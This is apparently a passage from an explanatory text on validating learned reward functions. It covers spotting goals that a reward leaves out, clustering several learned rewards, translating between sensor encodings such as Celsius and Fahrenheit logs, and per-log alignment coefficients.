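The seven steps use the old reward as the standard, but it may omit part of the goal, such as humidity. To look for such omissions, a person can compare two situations that differ only in something neither reward measures. If they clearly prefer one, both rewards may be missing part of the goal.

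When there are several learned rewards and no trusted one, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping them by the distance between them. They consider a larger group more likely to be right, because different methods arrived at similar answers. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods learned from the same people, who may all have overlooked the same thing.

### When no paired logs exist

A known conversion formula or a simulator can produce both encodings of the same situation. Running both encoders on saved raw recordings, such as video, also works. Without any of these, a few measured reference points help. For example, two known temperatures, such as 15 and 25 °C, determine a linear scale, although they would not reveal the new thermometer's lower limit.

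Matching two separate logs by their statistics is risky. If the room was usually at 20 °C last winter and 64.4 °F (18 °C) this winter, matching the most common readings would move the target down by 2 °C. A translator learned from unpaired images, like the one used for robots with different bodies, also needs testing on the task itself.

If no translation is available, a person can still judge trajectories from each log separately, which gives each reward its own alignment coefficient. If both coefficients are high, both rewards match that person's judgement on the examples, but the rewards may still differ on other trajectories.
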